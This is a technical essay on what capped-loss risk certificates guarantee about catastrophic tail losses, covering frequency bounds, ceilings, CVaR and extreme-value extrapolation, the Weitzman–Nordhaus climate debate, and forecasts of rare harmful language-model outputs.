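Most of the improvement over the older clipping bound comes from a better inequality, and a smaller part from the smoother function. The newer clipping bound subtracts λ/2 times the mean square of the clipped rewards instead of a separate range term. It is tightest when the product w × r is clipped at 1/λ. Clipping only the weight, which is more common, is equally good when every reward is 0 or 1 and worse otherwise.

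These bounds also help in choosing among rules. Picking the rule with the highest raw estimate favours rules that the log barely covers, because a few huge weights can inflate their estimates. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend maximising a lower bound. In 110 trials on 11 datasets, Sakhi and colleagues found that choosing by lower bound never picked a rule worse than the old one, while choosing by ordinary estimate sometimes did. For rules learned from the log, they add the PAC-Bayes divergence to log(1/δ) in the margin and smooth the old rule's probability instead of the whole weight.

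*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends this learning method to logs that arrive in batches. According to the paper, a team cannot use the 2024 result to retrain on all past data when a new batch arrives, and the result's variance-like term does not vanish even if the old rule is already the best one.

Sakhi and colleagues leave open the case of *doubly robust* estimators, which predict each reward with a model and use weights only to correct the prediction errors. The correction w × (r − prediction) can be a very large positive or negative number, so clipping it can raise or lower the average.

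## What the certificate says about catastrophic losses

A certificate for the capped risk R_B limits how often a loss can reach the cap B, but not how far above B it can go. A team can therefore use it to show that very large losses are rare, but would need separate evidence to show that those losses would be bearable.

### Two systems with the same certificate

Consider two systems whose losses follow the same distribution up to a cap of 10. Both exceed the cap in one case out of 10,000 and have a capped risk of 0.30. Every loss above the cap is 11 in the mild system and a million in the severe one.

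| | Mild system | Severe system |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability q_B | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Capped risk R_B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Left-out risk T_B | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Risk R | 0.30 | 100.3 |

Clipping turns both 11 and a million into 10, so clipped samples from the mild and severe systems have the same distribution. A certificate is computed from the clipped sample, so its value also has the same distribution for both systems, whichever inequality the team uses. With a billion test cases, the team would know R_B and q_B almost exactly but still could not tell the systems apart.

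For the same reason, no formula can turn clipped losses into a valid certificate for the full risk. Such a certificate would have to be at least 100.3 in 95% of samples from the severe system, and therefore also in 95% of samples from the mild system, whose risk is 0.30. If the large loss were a billion instead of a million, the certificate would have to be at least 100,000.

The raw losses contain more information than the clipped ones. A test on 10,000 cases has a 63% chance of including at least one loss above the cap, and the team can then see from the raw losses whether it is 11 or a million. In the other 37% of tests, no loss exceeds the cap, so the raw losses give no information about how large such a loss could be.

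### Reading the certificate as a limit on frequency

The clipped loss equals B whenever L is at least B, and it is never negative. Its average is therefore at least B times the probability that L is at least B, which gives

P(L ≥ B) ≤ R_B / B.

The right-hand side is the capped risk divided by the cap. Researchers report this number when they rescale losses to lie between 0 and 1, so a rescaled certificate is also an upper bound on how often the loss reaches the cap.

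Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a certificate of 0.0146 for the capped loss on MNIST. They used a probability floor of 0.00001, so the loss reaches the cap when the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.00001 or less. The certificate implies, with 96.5% confidence, that this happens in at most 1.46% of new cases. The certificate for the error rate also limits these cases, because a network that gives the correct digit so little probability always picks another digit, but its limit is weaker, at 2.79%.

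The inequality also gives P(L ≥ t) ≤ R_B/t for any threshold t below the cap. A probability of 0.01 for the correct digit corresponds to a loss of 4.6, which is 40% of the cap, so at most 0.0146/0.4 = 3.65% of new images get a probability of 0.01 or less.

This reading requires knowing the floor, which García-Pérez and colleagues do not state. Their certificate of about 0.17 means that the loss reaches the cap in at most about 17% of cases, but without the floor we can't tell how bad a prediction has to be to reach it.

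### Counting the exceedances

The bound R_B/B on the share of cases that reach the cap is usually loose, because it is exact only if every loss is either zero or at least B. For the team's log loss, with a cap of 10 and a certificate of 0.42, the bound is 4.2%. If the model was fixed before the test, the team can get a much tighter bound by counting the test cases that reach the cap.

Suppose none of the 10,000 test cases exceeds the cap. If each case has probability q_B of exceeding it, the probability of this result is (1 − q_B)^10,000, which falls to 5% when q_B is 0.0003. So with 95% confidence, q_B is at most 0.0003. In general, if none of n cases exceeds the cap, the 95% upper limit on q_B is about 3/n.

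The same binomial calculation also covers tests with exceedances. One exceedance in 10,000 cases gives a limit of 0.00047, and five give 0.00105. Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.0122 to the observed fraction, so for a test with no exceedances its limit is about 40 times higher than the exact one. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) found a similar difference for systems that answer only when they are confident enough. The exact binomial bound let them answer more cases than Hoeffding's inequality did, and it still kept the rate of broken guarantees within δ.

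The team can also use the largest test loss as its threshold, without choosing a value beforehand. With 95% confidence, a new case has a probability of at most 0.0003 of exceeding the largest of 10,000 test losses. This bound fails only if all 10,000 test cases miss a range of large losses with a total probability above 0.0003, which has less than a 5% chance of happening. If the largest test loss was 7.6, the team can say with 95% confidence that losses above 7.6 occur at a rate of at most three in 10,000, but not how large those losses are.

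### A million uses

Even a frequency as low as 0.0003 can matter if people use the system often. Over a million uses, it would mean about 300 exceedances. If each has a loss of a million, they add 300 to the average loss per use, compared with the 0.42 that the team certified for the capped part.

The true frequency of losses above the cap may be much lower than the limit and still matter. If it is one in 100,000, a test on 10,000 cases will probably contain no such losses, but a million uses would produce ten on average. If each were a loss of a million, they would add 10 to the risk.

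To show with 95% confidence that a million uses will bring at most one exceedance on average, the team needs three million test cases with no exceedances. To show with the same confidence that the chance of even one exceedance in a million uses is below 5%, it needs about 58 million test cases with none. Few teams could run such a test if a person had to check each case.

These calculations also assume that the uses are independent and come from the same source as the test. A fault in one hospital's software could put the wrong units into every record it sends, causing hundreds of exceedances on the same day. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* reports that deployment on groups of related cases violated the premise of every certificate it audited. A conservative correction for each group restored validity, but the systems then answered almost no cases, and the correction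 gives no guarantee for groups absent from the data.

### Is a limit on frequency enough?

Anyone with the test losses and the cap can recompute the limit on how often catastrophic losses occur, with no assumption about the tail of the loss distribution. Any finite bound on the full, uncapped risk requires a tail assumption, which the test cannot confirm.

People who disagree about how severe losses can be can also use the same capped certificate. An engineer who thinks that no loss can exceed 1,000 can multiply 0.0003 by 1,000 and add 0.3 to the risk. A critic who fears losses of a million can multiply the same 0.0003 by a million and add 300. They then disagree about the size of the worst losses, which they can discuss using other evidence.

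Research on certificates often assumes that the loss is bounded. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), for example, compares methods for "selective deployment under bounded loss" on six properties. The assumption is harmless when the loss really is bounded.

The objection is that people who ask whether a system is safe mostly want to know about its worst failures. A regulator choosing between the mild and the severe system gets no help from their capped certificates. The developer of the severe system also has no reason to improve it if the regulator looks only at the capped risk. Reducing its catastrophic losses from a million to 11 would lower the true risk from 100.3 to 0.30 but leave the capped risk unchanged.

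This objection also applies to certificates for an error rate, even though they have no explicit cap. If every wrong answer does at least one unit of harm, counting each wrong answer as 1 is the same as capping the harm at 1, so a spelling mistake and a fatal medical recommendation count equally.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) acknowledge in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* that their method ignores the severity of errors. They want a language model to answer only when it has enough evidence, so that at most 2% of its answers are wrong. For each token, they compute the lift, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability to a simple baseline's. They clip the lift between 0 and 12, average it over the answer, and let the model answer only if the average is above a threshold. The clipping applies to the evidence for an answer.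 The method ignores severity because it counts all errors alike.

The method blocked 96% of 100 biomedical examples in which the model gave a confident wrong answer that could cause serious harm, compared with 18% to 31% for three alternatives. One example was the claim that cimetidine, an ulcer drug, is a standard treatment for lung cancer. Akter and colleagues state that the 96% was observed, not certified: "Our method controls error frequency, not error severity." They advise adding a separate detector for harmful content in high-stakes uses.

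Their 95% interval for the 96% is also too narrow. They give 94% to 98%, but 96 successes in 100 examples support only about 90% to 99%. By their own formula, a low baseline probability raises the lift, yet they suggest that dangerous claims tend to have a low lift because the baseline gives those claims a low probability.

The printed procedure also cannot ensure its 2% limit on how often errors occur, because it calculates the threshold from the clipped lifts alone, without using the 2% target or any record of which answers were wrong. The experiments used thresholds chosen to give about 2% errors on validation data. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* found that thresholds set from the observed error rate, without a certified margin, exceeded their error budget in up to 73% of trials.

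The defenders are right that a valid limit on the frequency of catastrophic losses is worth having. But to call its system safe, a team also needs a limit on their severity, which the test does not provide.

### Real caps and accounting caps

Sometimes something in the world already stops the loss at B, which makes B a *real cap*. A trading program that can spend only the money in its account cannot lose more than the account holds. An interlock, which cuts the power when a machine gets too hot, limits the damage a faulty controller can do. With a real cap the left-out risk is zero, so the certificate for R_B covers the full risk.

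An *accounting cap*, such as the floor p_min in scoring code, limits only the recorded loss. Removing the floor would change the reported score but leave the model's users no better or worse off.

A real cap can fail, and the team should include the failure rate in its calculation. Suppose the controller would cause a loss of a million in 0.0003 of uses, and an interlock designed to prevent that loss fails one time in 1,000. If the interlock fails no more often when the controller does than at other times, the risk from these events falls from 300 to 0.3. But a power surge that makes the controller malfunction might also disable the interlock. If the interlock failed in one in ten of these events, the remaining risk would be 30.

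A cap can also be real for one party and an accounting cap for another. If an insurance policy pays at most B, the insurer's loss on that policy is capped, but the policyholder bears any loss above B. A team that relies on a real cap should therefore state what stops the loss at the cap, how often that mechanism fails and who bears any loss above the cap.

### The ceiling in Weitzman's climate analysis

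Economists had a similar dispute about climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that an assumed ceiling on harm can determine the result of a cost–benefit analysis.

His model compares consumption today, set to 1, with consumption C in about two centuries, after subtracting climate damage. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people, and he sets its value at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, which he considers plausible, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much if consumption falls to 10% of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to 1%.

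If the logarithm of C followed a bell curve with a known spread, the expected value of an extra unit would be finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this uncertainty turns the bell curve into Student's t-distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the distance from the center. The value of an extra unit grows exponentially as the logarithm of C falls, which outweighs the shrinking probabilities and makes the expected value infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected value stays infinite for any finite number of them.

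To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, which caps the harm. He calls the floor ad hoc but derives it from λ, a measure of how much a society would pay to avoid its own destruction. With λ = 100, the society would pay about 1% of its consumption to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of destruction. For η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ).

The same model gives the share of consumption that a society would pay to remove a probability q of catastrophe. Welfare is λ at today's consumption and zero at the floor, so accepting the risk gives an expected welfare of (1 − q)λ. Paying a share w for safety leaves a welfare of 1 + λ − 1/(1 − w). The two are equal when

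w = qλ / (1 + qλ).

Weitzman gives a result of 83% for q = 0.005 and λ = 1,000. The other rows of the table use the same formula and probability.

| λ | Floor on consumption | Share of consumption a society would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 98% |

A λ of 100 roughly matches estimates of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. Weitzman expects the value for a whole civilization to be much higher, and hopes at best to know it to within a factor of ten. With that much uncertainty, his formula gives answers as far apart as 33% and 83%. He proves a general version, the *dismal theorem*, which states that for any fixed amount of data, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does.

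The capped certificate has the same weakness. For a fixed cap, more data give a more precise value of R_B, but no amount of data limits how large the harm above the cap could be. Weitzman's total includes the catastrophe, so a reader can see it change with the ceiling, but the problem does not show in a certificate for R_B because the catastrophe is left out.

Weitzman rejects the usual practice of cutting off the tail at an arbitrary point. In his view, the only legitimate solution is strong prior knowledge that total damage is limited, which amounts to a real cap. Some of the estimates he used already contained an accounting cap. The 2007 report of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, had altered several published probability curves for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide so that none extended above 10 °C.

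Frequency still matters in his argument. He worries less about asteroids than about the climate because records of past collisions help to estimate the probability of another. He estimates that a very large impact within two centuries is about 10,000 times less likely than warming of more than 20 °C, which he puts at roughly 1%.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who developed one of the standard models of climate economics, replied that the infinite result depends on special assumptions. In a later draft of his criticism, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objects to the assumption that harm has no ceiling, because it implies that a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. Weitzman's floor does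 the same, so the two economists agree that a ceiling exists but disagree about whether anyone knows enough to say where it is.

Nordhaus also argues that the tail has to be very heavy for the theorem to apply. If the probability of consumption falling by a factor of more than x shrinks like 1/x^k, the expected value of an extra unit is infinite only when η is at least k. He estimated k from falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for falls of more than 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Even the lower estimate would require a larger η than Weitzman's, which is 2. Nordhaus puts the threshold at k + 1, but that formula applies when k describes the probability density of consumption, and his estimates describe the tail probability.

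These estimates are only weak evidence that the expected value is finite. The lower estimate has a standard error of 0.75, so the true k could be below 2. The estimate was also lower for the larger falls, so the tail seems to get heavier further out. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and no country's history includes a disaster that struck every country at once.

Nordhaus suggests cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity at about 12 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. He bases this limit on 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, in which temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the observed relationship overstates how much warming the gas causes, and Nordhaus treats that relationship as an upper limit.

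This would be a real cap on temperature, but Weitzman had already argued that capping temperature does not cap the harm. He thinks a rise of 10 to 20 °C would destroy the planet as we know it, and puts the probability of more than 10 °C at about 5%. A limit of 12 °C still allows part of that range, so the analysis must still include an estimate of how bad such a world would be.

Models disagree on that figure. Weitzman compares two formulas for the share of consumption that remains after warming of T degrees, 1/(1 + γT²) and exp(−γT²), where γ is set to match estimated damage at 2 or 3 °C. If both give a 2% loss at 2.5 °C, they give losses of 57% and 73% at 20 °C. Like the mild and severe systems, the formulas differ where there are no data to choose between them.

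In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, a reply to an earlier version of the criticism, Weitzman (2009) accepts that nobody would give up all consumption to avoid a climate catastrophe. He argues that the result still depends on how one thins or cuts off the tail. He adds that the great majority of cost–benefit analyses do not have this problem because they concern limited exposure. He regards climate change as one of a few exceptions because it could affect everything people own and depend on.

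Later work supports part of each position. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put heavy-tailed distributions into a model of the climate and the economy. The model's welfare estimates depended strongly on the tail, but the weight given to future generations could still matter. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concludes that no universal rule determines when cost–benefit analysis applies.

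Nordhaus's draft describes a practical way to check whether rare, extreme events determine a decision. A planner who sets building rules for the strongest earthquake expected in 100 years can repeat the analysis for 1,000 years, then 10,000, and see whether the rules keep changing. If they stop changing, ignoring even rarer earthquakes does little harm. The check works because geologists can estimate the size of earthquakes that nobody has recorded.

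A team with only a test sample cannot use the check in the same way. If its largest test loss is 7.6, the clipped sample mean is the same at caps of 10, 100 and 1,000, so the result would appear stable for both the severe system and the mild one.

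## Adding a guarantee for the tail

To certify the full risk R, a team has to add a bound on the left-out risk T_B to its certificate for the capped risk R_B. It can get this bound by assuming a limit on a moment of the loss. If it cannot justify such a limit, it may be able to use the largest possible loss, if known, or extrapolate from the largest losses in its test, if it is willing to.

### A known ceiling

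If no loss can exceed K, the left-out risk is at most (K − B) × q_B, as an earlier section showed, so

R ≤ R_B + (K − B) × q_B.

The right-hand side contains two unknowns, the capped risk R_B and the exceedance probability q_B, and the test gives a certificate for each. If each certificate fails with probability at most δ/2, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

Take K = 1,000, B = 10 and the team's usual 10,000 cases, with a clipped sample mean of 0.06 and no loss above the cap. The team allows each certificate a failure probability of 0.025:

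1. Hoeffding's inequality gives R_B ≤ 0.06 + 0.14.
2. A test with no exceedances gives q_B ≤ log(40)/10,000 = 0.00037.
3. The left-out risk is therefore at most 990 × 0.00037 = 0.37.

The full risk is at most 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.37, which comes to 0.56 when the terms aren't rounded first. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the whole range from 0 to 1,000 instead would give a margin of 12.

The fairer comparison is with the empirical Bernstein inequality, in the form Thomas and colleagues used for importance weights. With a mean of 0.06 and no loss above 10, the sample variance is at most 0.6. The table shows the resulting certificates for several ceilings. Its last column uses the same inequality, but only for the clipped part of the two-part certificate.

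| Ceiling K | Hoeffding, full range | Empirical Bernstein, full range | Two-part, Hoeffding | Two-part, empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 1,224 | 86 | 37 | 37 |

If a deployed ten-class classifier mixes in the uniform distribution with a weight of 10⁻¹¹, every class gets a probability of at least 10⁻¹², so the log loss is at most 27.6. The mixing has almost no effect on accuracy. With a ceiling this low, the empirical Bernstein inequality does as well alone as in the two-part form. When the ceiling is high and no observed loss exceeds the clipping threshold, the two-part form is better by a factor of up to 2.3, because its range term is 3.7 × K/n, compared with 8.6 × K/n for the empirical Bernstein inequality.

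Test losses above the cap change the comparison, because the two-part form counts each one as if it had reached the ceiling. With five such losses, the tail term rises from 0.37 to 1.15. If all five are 12, the empirical Bernstein inequality gives a bound of 0.94, and the better version of the two-part form gives 1.25. If all five are 1,000, the bounds are 2.02 and 1.25, respectively.

The team can avoid the penalty for small exceedances by setting B to the largest test loss. They may make this choice after the test because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all caps at once, and the limit of 0.00037 also applies to the probability of exceeding the largest test loss. If the largest loss is 12, the certificate is 0.59. Each unit of B adds 0.0136 to the margin, so this works less well if the largest loss is in the hundreds.

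The two failure probabilities need not be equal. Giving 0.04 to the exceedance probability and 0.01 to the clipped mean lowers the certificate from 0.56 to 0.53, provided the team fixes the split in advance. But no inequality can make the tail term much smaller. Suppose a system loses 1,000 in just under three cases in 10,000 and nothing in the rest. Its risk is almost 0.30, and it has slightly more than a 5% chance of having no losses in the test. A formula whose bound holds 95% of the time must therefore give about 0.30 or more when a test has no losses.

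If the team trained a randomized model on the same data, both parts need the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Whether the loss exceeds B is a 0–1 loss, so the bound applies to how often this happens. With a divergence of 5 and no exceedances, q_B is at most 0.0014, and the tail term is 1.4 instead of 0.37.

The certificate is only useful if the ceiling K is small compared with the number of test cases n, because the tail term is at least 3.7 × K/n. With a ceiling of 1,000, the team would need about 370,000 cases without an exceedance to bring that term down to 0.01.

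### Bands of severity

One exceedance probability cannot distinguish losses slightly above the cap from losses near the ceiling. The team can do better by dividing the range into bands and limiting the frequency of each. Suppose it sets thresholds at 10 and 100 and knows that no loss exceeds 1,000. The area formula for the left-out risk then gives

T_10 ≤ 90 × P(L > 10) + 900 × P(L > 100).

Suppose 20 of the test losses are around 50 and none exceeds 100. The earlier formula, with a single threshold at 10, gives a bound of about 3.1 on the left-out risk. With two thresholds, and δ split three ways to cover the clipped mean as well, the upper limits on the probability of exceeding 10 and 100 are 0.0032 and 0.00041. The bound falls to 0.29 + 0.37 = 0.66. The 0.37 comes from possible losses between 100 and 1,000, none of which occurred in the test.

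The team has to fix the thresholds and a model before the test for this calculation. Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj (2024), in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, treat models learned from the same data. They divide the possible outcomes into M types, which may be kinds of misclassification or bands of a loss. Let **r** be the list of the M observed frequencies and **R** the list of the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all learned distributions over models at once,

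kl(**r** ‖ **R**) ≤ ( D + log(ξ/δ) ) / n,

where kl(**r** ‖ **R**) is the sum of r_j × log(r_j/R_j) over the types, D is the usual divergence from the prior, and ξ depends only on n and M.

This inequality limits every weighted sum of the frequencies. A hospital could assign a loss to each type of error, find the largest total loss that the inequality allows, and repeat the calculation when the losses change, without retraining the model or correcting for having tried several sets of losses. Bounding the risk means using the upper end of each band as its loss, so the top band still needs a ceiling. Without one, the result is a list of frequencies to which readers can assign their own losses.

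Adams and colleagues tested the bound on two-class versions of MNIST and of HAM10000, a collection of images of skin lesions. They assigned a loss of 1 to one kind of mistake and 3 to the other. With 94% confidence, the expected loss was at most 0.264 on MNIST and 0.838 on HAM10000. They also compared their joint inequality with separate bounds for each kind of mistake, measuring how much of the space of possible frequencies each method could not rule out. The joint inequality left a smaller share on MNIST (0.0025 against 0.0028) and a slightly larger one on HAM10000 (0.0012 against 0.0011).

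For a fixed model, separate counts are the better choice. With three bands, 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the right-hand side of the joint inequality is 0.00122 even when D = 0, so a band with no test cases could have a frequency of 0.00122, three times the 0.00041 from counting. With ten bands the right-hand side is 0.0039. The joint inequality has an advantage when D is large, because joining the bands then adds relatively little to the right-hand side and all the frequencies share a single allowance, whereas separate bounds would let each frequency use the full allowance.

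The method requires independent cases from one source and a finite number of types. Adams and colleagues leave controlling a whole continuous loss distribution to future work.

### The average of the worst cases

An average over all cases can hide a bad tail, so people who manage financial or safety risks often use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction a of cases. With a = 0.01, it is the average of the worst 1%. An equivalent definition, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, is

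CVaR_a(L) = the smallest value, over all t, of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/a.

The best t is the *quantile* that a fraction a of cases exceed. The formula adds to t the average amount by which those cases exceed it.

Clipping affects CVaR more than the mean. For any t, replacing L by min(L, B) lowers E[max(L − t, 0)] by at most E[max(L − B, 0)], which is T_B. The CVaR formula divides this expectation by a, so clipping understates CVaR by at most T_B/a. The gap is exactly T_B/a whenever q_B is at most a, because all the losses above the cap are then in the worst fraction.

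In the heavy-tailed example, where P(L > t) = t^(−1.5), a cap of 100 removes 0.2 from a risk of 3, or 7%. The average of the worst 1% of losses is 64.6, and the same cap lowers it by 0.2/0.01 = 20, or 31%. In the severe system from the previous section, clipping leaves out a risk of 100, so it understates the average of the worst 1% by 100/0.01 = 10,000.

To certify a tail average, the team first bounds the clipped CVaR. Any fixed t in the formula gives an upper bound, so the team can choose t = 5 before the test and certify the average excess over 5, which lies between 0 and 5 after clipping at 10. If the sample average is 0.01, the empirical Bernstein inequality with a failure probability of 0.025 gives an upper bound of 0.022 on the true average. The clipped CVaR for the worst 1% is therefore at most 5 + 0.022/0.01 = 7.2. The team then adds T_B/a to cover the unclipped loss. If losses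 can't exceed 1,000 and no loss in the sample exceeds 10, the left-out risk is at most 0.37, which adds 37 and raises the bound to about 44.

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, replace the ceiling with a moment. They assume that E[L^p] is at most m_p for every model in the class, for some p between 1 and 2, so the variance may be infinite. Their estimator clips each loss at

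B = (m_p × n)^(1/p),

which they call truncation, and picks the model with the smallest clipped CVaR on the sample. Its true, unclipped CVaR exceeds that of the best model by at most a term for the complexity of the class plus

(C/a) × m_p^(1/p) × n^(−(p−1)/p),

where C depends on p and the confidence level. The cap is the one that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proposed for the mean, and the rate is the one that Bernstein's inequality gives for a clipped mean, divided by a. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this dependence on n and a without stronger assumptions. The unclipped sample CVaR reaches the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, so Mulumudi and colleagues recommend clipping for its stability.

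The factor 1/a makes the guarantee weak when a is small. For m_2 = 4, 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, the cap is 200 and the term above is 15.8 at a = 0.01. The moment assumption alone limits the average of the worst 1% to √(4/0.01) = 20. At a = 0.1 the term falls to 1.6, and the limit is 6.3. The values 15.8 and 1.6 are optimistic because the printed proof drops a term for the search over t, described there as of order 1/√n.

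Choosing between models by their tail averages (CVaR) can also be unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues construct an example with two models, one of which truly has the lower CVaR, and a loss with moments only up to order p < 2. With n observations, the probability that changing a single one reverses the choice falls no faster than n^(−(p−1)), up to logarithmic factors. A team that picks a model by its average loss on the worst 1% of cases should check whether removing the largest loss changes the choice.

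Clipping doesn't change quantiles below the cap B, because the number of cases above any value t < B stays the same. If the team wants an upper limit for the 99th percentile, it can use the 84th largest of its 10,000 test losses. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of new cases exceed that value, whatever the shape of the tail. If the value is below B, the clipped and unclipped data give the same limit. But it limits only how often losses exceed that value, not by how much.

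### Extrapolating from the largest losses

Without a ceiling or a defensible moment, a team can fit a curve to the largest losses in its sample and extend it. *Extreme value theory* supplies the curve. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into any limiting shape at all, that shape is one of three. The corresponding approximation for the tail above a high threshold u is the generalized Pareto formula

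P(L > u + x) ≈ q_u × (1 + cx/s)^(−1/c),

where s is a scale and c describes the shape. When c is near zero the tail is exponential, a positive c gives a power-law tail, and a negative c gives a tail that ends at a finite value. For c below 1, the left-out risk at a cap of u is

T_u ≈ q_u × s/(1 − c).

In the heavy-tailed example with u = 100, the correct values are q_u = 0.001, s = 66.7 and c = 2/3, which give the true left-out risk of 0.2. But a test with 10,000 cases has only about ten losses above 100, so the usual estimate of c has a standard error of about 0.53. With s still at 66.7, an estimate of c that is one standard error too low gives a left-out risk of 0.08, and one that is a standard error too high gives an infinite risk. A lower threshold leaves more losses to estimate from, but the formula may not be accurate there.

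The extrapolation assumes the losses beyond the sample follow the same curve as the largest losses in it. In theory, this becomes true far enough into the tail for a large family of distributions, but the theory does not give a threshold.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested such an extrapolation. Their aim was to predict from a small evaluation how a language model would behave over many more queries. For each query they measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. The forecast has four steps:

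1. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). The score can take any value, so a straight line through the scores never predicts a probability above 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the evaluation.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score, as a function of the score.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

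A straight line is correct if the scores have the tail of the *Gumbel distribution*, the limiting shape that goes with exponential tails. Jones and colleagues motivate this choice by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and otherwise rely on how well it works. On this line, −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.001, the factor is 0.75. The forecast is 0.0056 for the worst in 10,000 and 0.02 for the worst in 100,000.

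The forecasts were made from evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked against up to 90,000 further queries, for 19 chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the measured value in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had larger errors and underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel line.

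These results support using the method for planning but not as a certificate. A 95% certificate can be too low at most 5% of the time, but these forecasts were too low about a third of the time. The average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, so if 72% of the forecasts were within one power of ten, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The absolute errors were below 0.02, since most of the probabilities were tiny.

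Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the fit depends on only ten scores, that they give no uncertainty estimates, and that the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. That would no longer be true if users adapted their requests to the model. Most of their experiments measure the probability of one harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and looked for a key word, the average error was 0.17 powers of ten.

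In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) remove the need for a fixed sentence by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting with importance weights. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the model itself. Their estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries matched the worst-case risk on the remaining 70%. That is an easier test than a hundredfold extrapolation. The queries were also rewrites of 309 originals and were split at random, so versions of the same request could be in both groups.

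Both methods forecast how likely a harmful answer is, not how much harm it would do.

### Reading someone else's certificate

Six questions are usually enough to tell what a published certificate covers.

1. **What did the team cap?** If it clipped the model's output, check that the clip also runs in the deployed version. If it capped the loss, or scored with a probability floor, the certificate is for R_B only.
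2. **Where is the cap, in the units of the loss?** Multiply a rescaled certificate by B to recover the original units. For log loss, look for the floor p_min or the smoothing weight.
3. **Who chose B, and when?** The choice should come before the test, from separate data, from a list with a correction for its length, or from a bound that holds for all caps at once. A cap that the developer picked because it made the certificate small needs a bound on T_B beside it.
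4. **How many test cases exceeded B, and how large were they?** For a fixed model, the count usually gives a much tighter limit on q_B than R_B/B does.
5. **What does the certificate assume about the tail?** It may rely on a ceiling, a moment, a fitted curve or nothing at all. A certificate that relies on nothing can't be for the full risk of an unbounded loss. For a ceiling, ask what enforces it. For a moment, ask whether the value came from the same sample.
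6. **Which model and which cases does it cover?** The certified model may be randomized, compressed or smoothed while the one in use is none of these. The cases may come from a benchmark, or, for some language-model certificates, only from contexts in the training text.

A certificate that answers all six might read: "We fixed the model and a cap of 10 before the test. None of the 10,000 independent cases exceeded the cap, and the largest loss was 7.6. With 95% confidence, the capped risk is at most 0.20 and at most 3.7 cases in 10,000 exceed the cap. The contract limits any loss to 1,000, so the expected loss of the deployed model on cases like these is at most 0.56." A reader who believes the contract would allow losses of 10,000 can replace 1,000 with that number and get a bound of 3.9.
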